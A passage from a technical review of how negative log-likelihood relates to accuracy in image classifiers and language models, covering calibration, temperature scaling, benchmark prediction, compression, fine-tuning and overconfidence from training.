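| 0.60 | impossible |
| 0.70 | 83.0% |
| 0.80 | 80.0% |
| 0.90 | 82.0% |
| 0.95 | 84.7% |
| 0.99 | 89.3% |
| 0.999 | 92.8% |

The accuracy a rival needs is lowest when the rival is calibrated, and rises if it is underconfident or overconfident. At a confidence of 0.60, even a rival that never makes a mistake has the worse log-likelihood, because its NLL is $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.511. Veličković and colleagues stress that the critical accuracy approaches 100% as the confidence approaches 1.

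They also point out that an accurate but underconfident classifier can improve its log-likelihood by becoming more confident, even if its accuracy falls. A classifier that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.60 has an NLL of 0.551. One that is right only 77% of the time with a confidence of 0.80 has a lower, and therefore better, NLL of 0.542.

Recalibration removes these reversals. A temperature of 2.65 lowers the confidence of the classifier with 85% accuracy from 0.99 to 0.85. This reduces its NLL from 0.699 to 0.423, below the other classifier's 0.500. In this model, every recalibrated classifier has an NLL of $h(a)$, which falls as accuracy rises above 50%, so NLL and accuracy rank the recalibrated classifiers identically.

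Real classifiers vary their confidence from case to case, and Veličković and colleagues warn that there may be no single confidence that reproduces a real model's accuracy and NLL together. For example, Test B has 75% accuracy and an NLL of 0.347, but a classifier with one fixed confidence and 75% accuracy cannot have an NLL below 0.562. Temperature scaling should therefore strengthen the correlation between accuracy and NLL without making it perfect. This assumes that miscalibration has little to do with accuracy. If the least accurate models in a collection were also the most overconfident, the raw NLL would exaggerate the differences between the models, and temperature scaling could weaken the correlation.

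### The calibrated log-likelihood

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) had already published the evidence needed to test this prediction, in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. They were comparing ways of building ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks or of several noisy versions of one network, and noticed that the ranking by log-likelihood changed with the temperature. Researchers usually leave the temperature at 1, where one method may happen to be well calibrated and another not. Ashukha and colleagues therefore proposed the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood after temperature scaling on held-out data.

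Fitting the temperature requires held-out data, but the CIFAR datasets provide only a training set and a test set. Networks trained on only part of the training set could not be compared with others trained on all of it. Splitting the test set avoids that problem but gives noisier results. Ashukha and colleagues split the test set at random into two halves, fitted the temperature on each half and measured the log-likelihood on the other. They repeated this five times with different splits and averaged the results, a procedure they call test-time cross-validation.

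The experiments used four network architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The ensembles ranged from independently trained networks ("deep ensembles") to networks with random noise in their weights, with up to 100 members on CIFAR and 50 on ImageNet. The correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86 before temperature scaling and above 0.95 afterwards, as the simple model predicts.

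Here are their CIFAR-10 results for single networks and for deep ensembles of ten, in order of error rate.

| Classifier | Error rate | NLL after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, single | 5.83% | 0.223 |
| ResNet-110, single | 4.69% | 0.150 |
| VGG16, ensemble | 4.57% | 0.148 |
| ResNet-164, single | 4.52% | 0.144 |
| WideResNet, single | 3.70% | 0.125 |
| ResNet-110, ensemble | 3.63% | 0.112 |
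| ResNet-164, ensemble | 3.50% | 0.107 |
| WideResNet, ensemble | 3.01% | 0.095 |

Ranking the classifiers by either column gives the same order. The WideResNet ensemble's NLL is well below 0.135, the lowest possible for a classifier with the same error rate and one fixed confidence, so the ensemble must be less confident on the cases it gets wrong. From its NLL alone, the $\ln 2$ bound shows only that its error rate is at most 13.7%.

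Temperature scaling also changed how some methods compared. On CIFAR-10, several techniques for adding noise to a network's weights or activations had seemed to improve on a single network. After scaling, the single network came close to them on three of the four architectures. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles moved to first place for two architectures.

The most striking case came from ImageNet. Test-time augmentation means showing each member of an ensemble a different random crop or mirror image of the photograph. For deep ensembles it raised the accuracy but lowered the raw log-likelihood. With 50 networks, the error rate fell from 20.6% to 19.4%, and after temperature scaling the NLL improved too, from 0.788 to 0.739. The researchers traced the problem to the very aggressive crops that are customary on ImageNet, and milder crops avoided it. Averaging over such different views probably made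 the ensemble underconfident, since the confidence of an average can never exceed the average confidence of the members. (With only five networks, augmentation made even the scaled NLL worse, so this is no general rule about augmentation.)

The effect can be large. *Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) reports a ResNet-50 with an ImageNet accuracy of 79.0% and an NLL of 1.478. Its average confidence was far below its accuracy, and temperature scaling lowered its NLL to 0.872 without changing any predictions. The single ResNet-50 of Ashukha and colleagues had an accuracy of 76.1% and an NLL of 0.938 after scaling. The more accurate network therefore has the better NLL after scaling, although its raw NLL makes it look far worse.

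The correlation of 0.95 needs some caution because many of the classifiers in the study were the same ensemble at different sizes. Adding members tends to improve accuracy and log-likelihood together, so the points are not independent, and a collection of unrelated models could well show more scatter.

A single temperature also cannot correct every kind of miscalibration. The next table shows NLL values from *h-calibration* (2025) for four ImageNet networks before recalibration, after temperature scaling, and after the more flexible method the paper proposes.

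| Network | Raw | Temperature scaling | More flexible method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| PNASNet-5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The networks are in the same order in all three columns, but the gaps between them change. The last two have almost the same log-likelihood after temperature scaling, but differ by 0.06 after the flexible method. The calibrated log-likelihood of PNASNet-5 therefore still reflected a good deal of miscalibration that a single temperature could not remove.

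Some researchers regard the dependence on accuracy as a defect. *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning* (2020) argues that the NLL and the Brier score, measured on real data, favour accurate and highly confident classifiers because each test case has only one definite label. Both scores do favour accuracy, since they include a refinement term, but the claim about confidence is weaker because both are strictly proper even with such labels.

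Suppose a classifier makes $N$ predictions with a confidence of exactly 1 and gets $M$ of them wrong. Even one mistake makes the NLL infinite, while the ECE is only $M/N$. This contradicts the paper's conclusion, drawn from the same example, that the NLL and Brier score punish miscalibration far less than the ECE does. The paper argues that these scores penalise only the $M$ mistakes, although all $N$ predictions are miscalibrated.

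### How the choice of models affects the correlation

A correlation describes a collection of models as much as it describes two measures. Suppose that the NLL follows accuracy along a straight line of slope $b$, with random scatter of standard deviation $\sigma$ around it. If the accuracies in the collection have standard deviation $s$, the size of the correlation is

$$|r| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/(b^2 s^2)}}$$

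If the correlation between accuracy and log-likelihood is 0.95 across some collection of models, it falls to 0.84 for models with half the spread in accuracy and to 0.61 for models with a quarter of it. The slope of the relationship and the scatter around it are the same in all three cases.

In the CIFAR-10 results of Ashukha and colleagues, more accurate classifiers tend to have lower negative log-likelihood (NLL). Across their 34 results for single networks and ten-member ensembles, the correlation between the error rate and the scaled NLL is 0.95. Among the eight results for ResNet-110, it is 0.94. Without the two most accurate of those eight, the error rates lie between 4.46% and 4.90%, and the correlation drops to 0.69. In some pairs within that group, the more accurate result has the higher NLL. For example, an ensemble with 4.46% errors has an NLL of 0.139, while another with 4.73%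 errors has an NLL of 0.137.

Such reversals may come from sampling error in the accuracies rather than a flaw in the log-likelihood. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an error rate near 4.6% has a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points. The sampling error in the difference between two models is somewhat smaller, because both are tested on the same images. A few dozen images can therefore change the order of these ensembles by accuracy.

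Comparisons of methods on a single network are similarly narrow. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied 18 methods of estimating uncertainty to the same pretrained ResNet-50 and evaluated them on ImageNet. Most of the metrics had only medium correlations with one another across the methods. Two methods that were unusually good at flagging their own errors were also less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy from every method. When they repeated the study on CIFAR-10, the ranking of methods had a correlation of at most 0.5 with the ImageNet ranking for nine of the thirteen tasks. Results from small images, including many of those above, may not carry over to larger ones.

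For the ECE, widening the range of models can instead weaken the relationship with accuracy. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) evaluated 117,702 trained networks from a public collection that covers thousands of architectures on three image datasets. Among the CIFAR-10 networks with more than 90% accuracy, the more accurate ones had lower ECE. This pattern disappeared when they included all the architectures in one part of the collection.

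A model with one fixed confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$ has a calibration error of $|c - a|$, which suggests why accuracy and ECE are correlated among good networks. If these networks all have a confidence of around 0.98, the error is 0.98 minus the accuracy, so each extra point of accuracy removes a point of calibration error. The best networks in the collection roughly fit this description. One that a search algorithm picked for its accuracy was right 93.9% of the time and had an ECE of 4.2%. Weaker networks need not share that confidence. A network that is right 60% of the time with a confidence of 0.60 has no calibration error, and adding such networks to the collection destroys the correlation. They don't have the same effect on the correlation between accuracy and NLL, because a calibrated network with 60% accuracy still has a large refinement term.

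Calibration and accuracy can also be compared across datasets instead of across models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) plots the ECE against the error rate for several families of image classifiers on many datasets, including photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Over a wide enough range of datasets and corruptions, the two rise together. For some families, a power law fits the relationship well, with constants that differ by family. The paper suggests that the two are correlated because random noise in a model's outputs increases both the ECE and the error rate. But the correlation largely reflects how hard the different datasets are, so it gives little help in choosing between two models for the same dataset.

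In October 2025, Lavi and colleagues reported that the ECE had a stronger rank correlation with accuracy (−0.83) than the negative log-likelihood did (−0.69). Both correlations are negative because lower scores are better. Their ECE used bins with equal numbers of cases and squared the gaps. However, they seem to have ranked 21 ways of treating the outputs of the same kind of model, an ensemble of decision trees, rather than 21 different classifiers. They used six datasets, such as hospital records and credit applications.

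Several of the recalibration methods can shift all the probabilities towards one class, which temperature scaling cannot do when there are two classes. Such a shift moves some cases across the 0.5 threshold, which changes the accuracy. On stroke data, one of these methods cut the error rate from 6.75% to 4.89%. When a model is biased towards one class, removing the bias lowers both the ECE and the error rate, so we would expect the two to be correlated across recalibration methods.

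The NLL also depends on how confident a classifier's mistakes are, which doesn't affect accuracy. Isotonic regression, one of the methods, replaces the outputs with a step function that can reach probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Averaged over the six datasets, its NLL was 0.342, hardly better than the 0.346 of temperature scaling, although its ECE was much lower (0.028 against 0.122). A few mistakes at extreme probabilities would explain this and barely change the accuracy.

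Lavi and colleagues also correlated both measures with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. The NLL had the stronger correlation, at −0.50 against −0.22 for the ECE, which reverses the order found for accuracy. The AUC depends on how well the outputs separate the classes at every threshold, so it is closer to what the refinement term measures than accuracy is, which uses only the threshold of 0.5.

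## Loss and accuracy in language models

An image classifier's accuracy and NLL come from the same predictions on the same test cases, but a language model's usually come from different tests. Researchers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across a large body of text, and they track its NLL on general text held out from training (the "text NLL" below). They then measure its accuracy on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. They can also measure the NLL of the correct answer to a benchmark question when the model reads the question and the answer follows as its continuation (the "answer NLL"). Papers call both NLLs "the loss". The usual reasoning is that a lower text NLL leads to a lower answer NLL, which leads to higher accuracy, but either step can fail.

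NLLs per token are not comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. Many papers therefore report bits per byte, which is the total NLL of a text divided by $\ln 2$ and by the number of bytes in it. At four bytes per token, an NLL of 2.08 per token is 0.75 bits per byte.

### From answer NLL to accuracy

Suppose a question has $K$ options, and let $p(a_j)$ be the probability that the model gives to option $a_j$ out of everything it could write next. The answer NLL is $-\ln p(a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the correct option. To obtain a multiple-choice score, one ignores every continuation that is not on offer and rescales the rest to sum to one. The correct option then has the share

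$$s = \frac{p(a^*)}{p(a_1) + \dots + p(a_K)}$$

The model chooses the option with the largest share, and accuracy measures only whether that option is $a^*$. The table shows three imaginary models answering one question with four options.

| Model | $p$ of correct option | $p$ of wrong options | Answer NLL | Share of correct option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.002, 0.002, 0.001 | 4.61 | 0.67 | right |
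| B | 0.020 | 0.010, 0.005, 0.005 | 3.91 | 0.50 | right |
| C | 0.040 | 0.050, 0.005, 0.005 | 3.22 | 0.40 | wrong |

Model C gives the correct answer four times as much probability as model A does, so it has the lowest answer NLL. But it is the only model that chooses wrongly, because it gives even more probability to a wrong option. The rescaling removes the overall level of the probabilities and keeps only their ratios. Choosing the option with the largest share then removes the margin.

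A model always chooses the correct option if it assigns that option more than 0.5 of the total probability across the options. With four options, it always chooses wrongly if the correct one has less than 0.25. Between these values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a correct option with a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has the whole 0.6.

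Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step from log-likelihood to accuracy weakens the relationship between a model's score and its scale. They tested five model families with 70 million to 13 billion parameters, including versions saved during training. For each benchmark question, they correlated the models' scores with the computation used to train them. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. When they rescaled the probabilities to sum to one across the answer options, only 40% did. Converting these probabilities to Brier scores made little difference, and converting them to accuracy lowered the correlations further. Much of the weakening therefore happens when the wrong options enter the score, before anyone applies a right-or-wrong threshold.

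Schaeffer and colleagues explain why these fluctuations need not cancel out over many questions. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only if one of the two was competing with the correct answer for the highest probability, so a shift on one question does not offset a shift on another. They also found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, presumably because larger models give more probability to anything that looks like an answer. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

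Average accuracy across a benchmark is nevertheless often regular enough to forecast. It stays near chance while the answer NLL is high, rises as the NLL falls, and then levels off, so researchers fit an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to each benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) takes this method from Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicts the answer NLL on each of 17 tasks from the training computation, then converts each NLL to accuracy with that task's sigmoid. For a model left out of all the fits, the forecast overall benchmark score was 0.3837 and the observed score 0.3865.

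Loss predicts accuracy less well on other tasks. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) tests whether models can predict people's survey answers and their choices in psychology experiments. Its prompts were designed so that the answer NLL would predict accuracy. A sigmoid function of this NLL explained more than 40% of the variance in accuracy for 16 of 17 world regions in the survey, but for only 15 of 24 experiments.

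For small models, some researchers report the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct answer instead of accuracy. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), bits per byte on the correct answers gave smoother trends than accuracy for models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Smoother trends make it easier to choose training settings, but the measure ignores the probabilities of the wrong options, so it cannot show how many questions a model would get right.

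### Models pretrained on the same data

The strongest evidence for a tight link concerns the step from text NLL to answer NLL. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analysed more than 6,000 saved versions of language models. If $L_x$ is the NLL on a text corpus and $L_y$ the NLL of the correct answers to a benchmark, the two approximately followed

$$L_y = K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

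where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest NLLs that a model pretrained on the given data can reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the curve moved. Changing the pretraining data moved it a lot. Changing the model's size, the length of text it reads at once or the optimiser settings had almost no effect, and a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) usually moved it only slightly.

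Even the architecture mattered little. The comparison included Llama, a transformer, which can look back at every earlier token, and Mamba, which instead keeps a running summary of the text. The table gives averages over five text corpora and five benchmarks for models with about 420 million parameters, after training on roughly eight billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu contains web pages selected for educational content, C4 contains general web pages, and the Pile contains text from many kinds of sources.

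| Pretraining data | Architecture | Text NLL | Answer NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

Llama and Mamba have similar answer NLLs when trained on the same data. On FineWeb-Edu, Mamba has the better answer NLL, although Llama's text NLL is slightly better. Text NLL predicts answer NLL poorly across datasets. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest text NLL, but their answer NLL is far worse than that of the models trained on FineWeb-Edu. Much of this gap comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, where Mamba's answer NLL was 2.14 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 4.51 after training on the Pile.

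These results do not extend to accuracy by themselves. Mamba never did better than chance on ARC Challenge, but its answer NLL followed the fitted curve there, as it did elsewhere. The $\ln 2$ bound from the previous section does not help either, because all the answer NLLs in the table are far above $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on a stronger version of the claim, which they call the "perplexity-capability correspondence". It holds that models pretrained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity. They use it to reduce the work of comparing model designs. If the correspondence holds, a researcher can train small versions of two designs, see which reaches a given text NLL with less computation, and skip most of the benchmark tests.

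Their test case was the old question of whether the layers that rescale a transformer's internal values should come before each block of computation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). They trained hundreds of models with between 4 million and 134 million parameters and concluded from the text NLL that pre-norm is better. To check that text NLL corresponds to accuracy, they plotted one against the other on several benchmarks, and models of both designs followed the same trend. Unlike the earlier study, this check uses accuracy, but only on tasks easy enough for very small models to beat chance.

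*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) adds evidence from larger differences in training, comparing several strategies for making limited training text go further. When average accuracy on five benchmarks was plotted against bits per byte on held-out text, all strategies and model sizes fell on a single curve. However, the average can hide disagreements on individual benchmarks, and results for single tasks are much less orderly.

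### Tasks that scale irregularly

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study whose models differed in size, amount of training and pretraining data. Performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the text NLL, such as exponentiating it, on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other tasks, performance got worse as the NLL improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy to fit.

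Text NLL and accuracy can still be related on these 61% of tasks. A sudden jump departs from a straight line, but the models after the jump still have lower NLL and higher accuracy than those before it. Some of the missing trends also come from the choice of models, as with the narrow collections of image classifiers described earlier. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, one collection of models showed no trend because their text NLLs were too similar, but a collection with a wider range did. Question format matters too. CommonsenseQA gave a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which used fewer answer choices, among other differences.

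Measuring the NLL on different text can reverse a comparison between training corpora. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on C4 and on RedPajama, a more varied corpus. For CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama seemed the better training data when they measured the NLL on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains far more code than C4. Training on RedPajama lowers the NLL on code without a matching gain on CoQA, so at any given NLL on code, the models trained on C4 do better on CoQA.

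An average NLL also does not show which parts of the text a model predicts well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the common assumption that this average is enough to predict performance on every task. It instead proposes a neural network that forecasts accuracy from the model's losses on individual tokens and its earlier benchmark results.

The 39% figure is compatible with the correspondence that Lourie and Cho relied on a year later. Suppose that accuracy on some task first falls and then rises as the text NLL improves. Two models with the same NLL still have the same accuracy, as the correspondence requires, but small models give a misleading forecast for large ones. The correspondence implies only that a design which reaches every NLL with less compute also reaches every level of accuracy with less compute. It fails when the pretraining data changes, which Lourie, Cho and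 colleagues name as perhaps the most important limitation of their method.

### Compressed models

Engineers often compress a trained language model to save memory, for example by storing its parameters with less precision. They commonly check the compressed model by measuring its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a test that needs no labelled questions.

Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, tested how well perplexity reflects accuracy in compressed models. The experiments used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and compressed them by replacing large parameter matrices with products of smaller ones. The strength of the correlation between perplexity and accuracy varied widely across benchmarks.

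| Benchmark | What the model does | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | chooses the likeliest ending of a description | 0.77 |
| PIQA | chooses the better way to do an everyday task | 0.75 |
| ARC Easy | answers easier school science questions | 0.68 |
| ARC Challenge | answers harder school science questions | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande | decides which of two nouns fills a gap | 0.45 |
| BoolQ | answers yes or no about a passage | 0.20 |

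Xu's explanation starts from the fact that accuracy depends on how a model ranks the options, while perplexity depends on the probabilities themselves. If compression makes all the options less probable by the same factor, perplexity gets worse but the model's choices stay the same. If it affects some options more than others, accuracy can change a lot while the average perplexity stays almost the same.

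Xu then gives three reasons why tasks differ. The first four benchmarks score a whole sequence of tokens, as perplexity does, while BoolQ scores a single token. The makers of WinoGrande removed questions that a model could answer from superficial patterns in the wording. In tasks such as BoolQ, the right and wrong answers are equally fluent, so a better sense of fluent English does not help a model choose between them.

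The last reason is the most convincing. Six benchmarks are too few to separate the three reasons, since only one benchmark uses single-token scoring. Filtering cannot be the full explanation, because HellaSwag's wrong answers were also filtered to fool language models, yet it has the strongest correlation.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) found a similar split in compressed models for financial tasks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the models in the same order as their drop in classification performance, but this did not hold for questions that require numerical answers. One compression method, GPTQ, had better perplexity than another, AWQ, but did worse on all the numerical tests. A third method, Wanda, preserved much more of the classification performance than of the numerical performance, which largely collapsed, and a single perplexity figure cannot show this difference.

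### Training after pretraining

The models people use are trained further after pretraining, to follow instructions or do particular tasks. A low text NLL at the end of pretraining does not guarantee the best model after this further training.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model with a higher loss after pretraining can do better after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task. The paper compares models that differed only in the strength of weight decay during pretraining. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, and its customary strength is 0.1. The clearest example was a model with one billion parameters, trained on 140 tokens of text per parameter. With weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, its text NLL was 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706, so its perplexity was about 10% higher at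 1.0 than at 0.1. Both models with stronger weight decay still did noticeably better than the 0.1 model after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks, and the 0.3 model did best.

In four of the five groups of models, the weight decay that gave the lowest text NLL was weaker than the one that gave the best results after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues suggest that strong weight decay makes a model easier to adapt. For example, a simple classifier could more easily tell positive film reviews from negative ones when it used the internal activity of a model trained with strong weight decay. Each group had only ten models at most, and a lower text NLL still tended to go with better results. The study shows that choosing the model with the lowest NLL can mean missing the best one, but it doesn't show that NLL is useless for choosing.

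Further training can also damage abilities that the text NLL does not measure. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) describes attempts to teach Llama 2, a mostly English model, other languages such as Basque. Leaving English text out of the new training data made almost no difference to the perplexity on held-out text, but it badly damaged the model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

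The paper then measured the perplexity of correct and incorrect answers separately. When the training data included English, the incorrect answers became less probable early in training, while the probability of the correct ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. The model became better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers with little change in its answer NLL, the reverse of what happened to model C above.

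After post-training, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy can be weak. *EvoLM* (2025) reports correlations close to zero between post-trained models' perplexity on held-out data and their accuracy on reasoning tasks. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, trained many versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on text in which they had replaced some words with related ones. They compared each version with a matched version trained only on the original sentences, then fine-tuned both on seven classification tasks. The improvement in perplexity correlated with the gain in accuracy at 0.38 when a language model chose the replacement words, and at 0.30 when they came from a dictionary. A correlation of 0.38 means that the improvement in perplexity accounts for about a seventh of the variance in the accuracy gains.

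*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker relationship, but it is weak evidence about larger models because its networks had only 16 million parameters. Most of them learned from data spread over many separate owners. Perplexity after pretraining ranged from 89 to 384 and had a correlation of 0.83 with perplexity on text from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Its correlation with the GLUE score after fine-tuning was only −0.28, where a negative sign is expected because lower perplexity is better. All the scores lay between 50.0 and 53.1. Networks of the same size with no pretraining scored between 50.9 and 52.6 after the same fine-tuning, so pretraining had contributed almost nothing to the scores that perplexity could predict.

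### Inputs unlike the training data

The relationship between loss and accuracy can also fail to hold, without any change to the model, if the test inputs differ from the training data. Veličković and colleagues show this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The rule is simple, but transformers have difficulty applying it to strings longer than those in their training data.

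In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy after every 100 of its 5,000 training steps. They compared each copy's NLL with its micro-F1 score, which equals accuracy when each case has exactly one label. On new strings of the training lengths, the correlation was −0.94, so copies with lower NLL were nearly always more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest NLLs.

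The reversal occurred because the network became very confident as it mastered short strings, and it stayed confident on long strings, where it was often wrong. The same effect raised the critical accuracy for overconfident classifiers. Temperature scaling on strings of the new length could restore the order, but it requires labelled examples of that length, which could be used to measure accuracy directly.

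The second experiment of Veličković and colleagues concerns long outputs. The model must copy a string of bits exactly, and the NLL is averaged over the bits. Suppose the string has $N$ bits, all 0 except the last, which is 1. If the model gives each 0 a probability of 0.999 but the final 1 a probability of only 0.001, it writes a 0 at the end and the copy is wrong.

| Length $N$ | Total NLL | Average NLL per bit | Copy |
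|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.692 | wrong |
| 100 | 7.0 | 0.070 | wrong |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 0.008 | wrong |

The average NLL approaches zero as the string gets longer, apart from the tiny loss on the correct zeros, even though the model fails every time. Veličković and colleagues prove that such failures are unavoidable for a broad class of transformers, because changing one bit of a very long input barely changes their output probabilities. If such a model confidently copies strings of zeros of any length, then beyond some length it must also write only zeros when the last bit is a one. If the model is certain about the all-zero strings, its average NLL on the strings it gets wrong tends to zero.

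They tested this on a small transformer trained to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google. In both, the NLLs of the two kinds of string grew closer as the strings got longer, while the probability of copying the final one correctly fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

Averaging causes the problem here. A single wrong prediction adds at least $\ln 2$ to the total NLL, so the total is at least $\ln 2$ whenever a model that always writes its most probable token gets the answer wrong. The error is still visible in the total for the longest string in the table, which is 7.9. But the average is only guaranteed to be at least $(\ln 2)/N$, or 0.0007 for 1,000 tokens. A long answer that depends on one number or name has the same problem, because its average NLL mostly reflects tokens that are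 easy to predict.

### Conditions for a reliable comparison

A model with lower loss sometimes does worse on benchmarks even when the models compared have the same pretraining data and no later training. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two transformers trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and one with 256 narrow ones. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on benchmarks. This is a counterexample to the finding that architecture hardly matters, although 256 layers is unusually deep and the difference in benchmark results was small.

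*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares methods of pretraining with smaller matrices. The method with the lowest perplexity was not the best on several groups of tasks. Across 90 saved models, however, predictions from perplexity alone had a correlation of about 0.87 with benchmark performance. Adding eight measurements of the networks' internal structure raised the correlation to about 0.9.

A lower text NLL is good evidence of higher accuracy if the models learned from the same data, the test inputs resemble that data, and nobody has compressed or fine-tuned the models since measuring the NLL. Models that learned from the same data and have the same average NLL are likely to be good at the same things. On unfamiliar inputs, a model's confidence may not match its accuracy. Large differences in NLL are more reliable evidence than small ones, and average accuracy over many benchmarks is easier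 to predict from NLL than accuracy on one.

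## Why training on log-likelihood can still leave a model miscalibrated

The NLL is strictly proper, yet many networks trained to minimise it are overconfident. Properness concerns the expected NLL over the whole population, for a forecaster who can give any probability to any input. Training instead minimises the average NLL over a finite set of examples, using only the functions the model can compute. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* gives overfitting and a mismatch between the model and the data as two reasons why a proper loss can still produce poor calibration.

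### How confidence outgrows accuracy

For a two-class network, let $m$ be the logit of the predicted class minus the other logit. The negative log-likelihood is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ for a correct prediction and $m$ higher for a wrong one. Suppose the network gets every training example and 90% of new examples right, with the same $m$ for every prediction. The table shows what happens if training only enlarges the logits.

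| Gap $m$ | Confidence | Training NLL | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

The training NLL falls with each row of the table and would reach zero only at an infinite gap, so an optimiser can always lower it by enlarging the logits further. A confidence of 0.9997 is appropriate on the training examples, because the network gets all of them right. But it still gets 10% of new examples wrong, so increasing the gap beyond 2.2 makes the test NLL worse. The test error is the same in all four rows.

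Larger logits are not harmful in themselves, and going from the first row to the second improves calibration. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) makes this point about Soudry and colleagues' theoretical result that gradient methods can keep widening the gaps between logits after the training error reaches zero. Calibration gets worse only when confidence grows and accuracy does not keep up.

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, observed this split between training and test data in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. With the Muon optimiser, which produced unusually large gaps, ECE fell to nearly zero on the training images but stayed high on the test images. They also prove that ECE is at most $K - 1$ times the average of $e^{-m}$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $m$ is now the smallest lead of the true class over its rivals within a small distance of the input.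 On the training data these leads grow, so the bound shrinks towards zero. But a misclassified test image has a negative lead, so it contributes more than 1 to the average. With ten classes and a test error of 10%, the bound is therefore above 0.9, which is barely informative because ECE cannot exceed 1.

If growing logits are the cause, preventing the growth should help. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, tested a training method that removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. In the networks the paper analyses, moving in that direction only rescales the logits. A simplified version converges to points where only higher confidence, not better class boundaries, could reduce the loss further. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary training and had a lower test loss and less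 overconfidence.

### Calibration during training

Guo and colleagues described the effect in 2017, when they trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and tracked its test results after each epoch (one pass through the training data). At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate tenfold, and both the test error and the test NLL dropped immediately. The NLL then rose again, but the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They concluded that training was making the network more accurate but its probabilities worse. Wider and deeper networks had higher ECE, and increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well beyond the point that gave the best accuracy.

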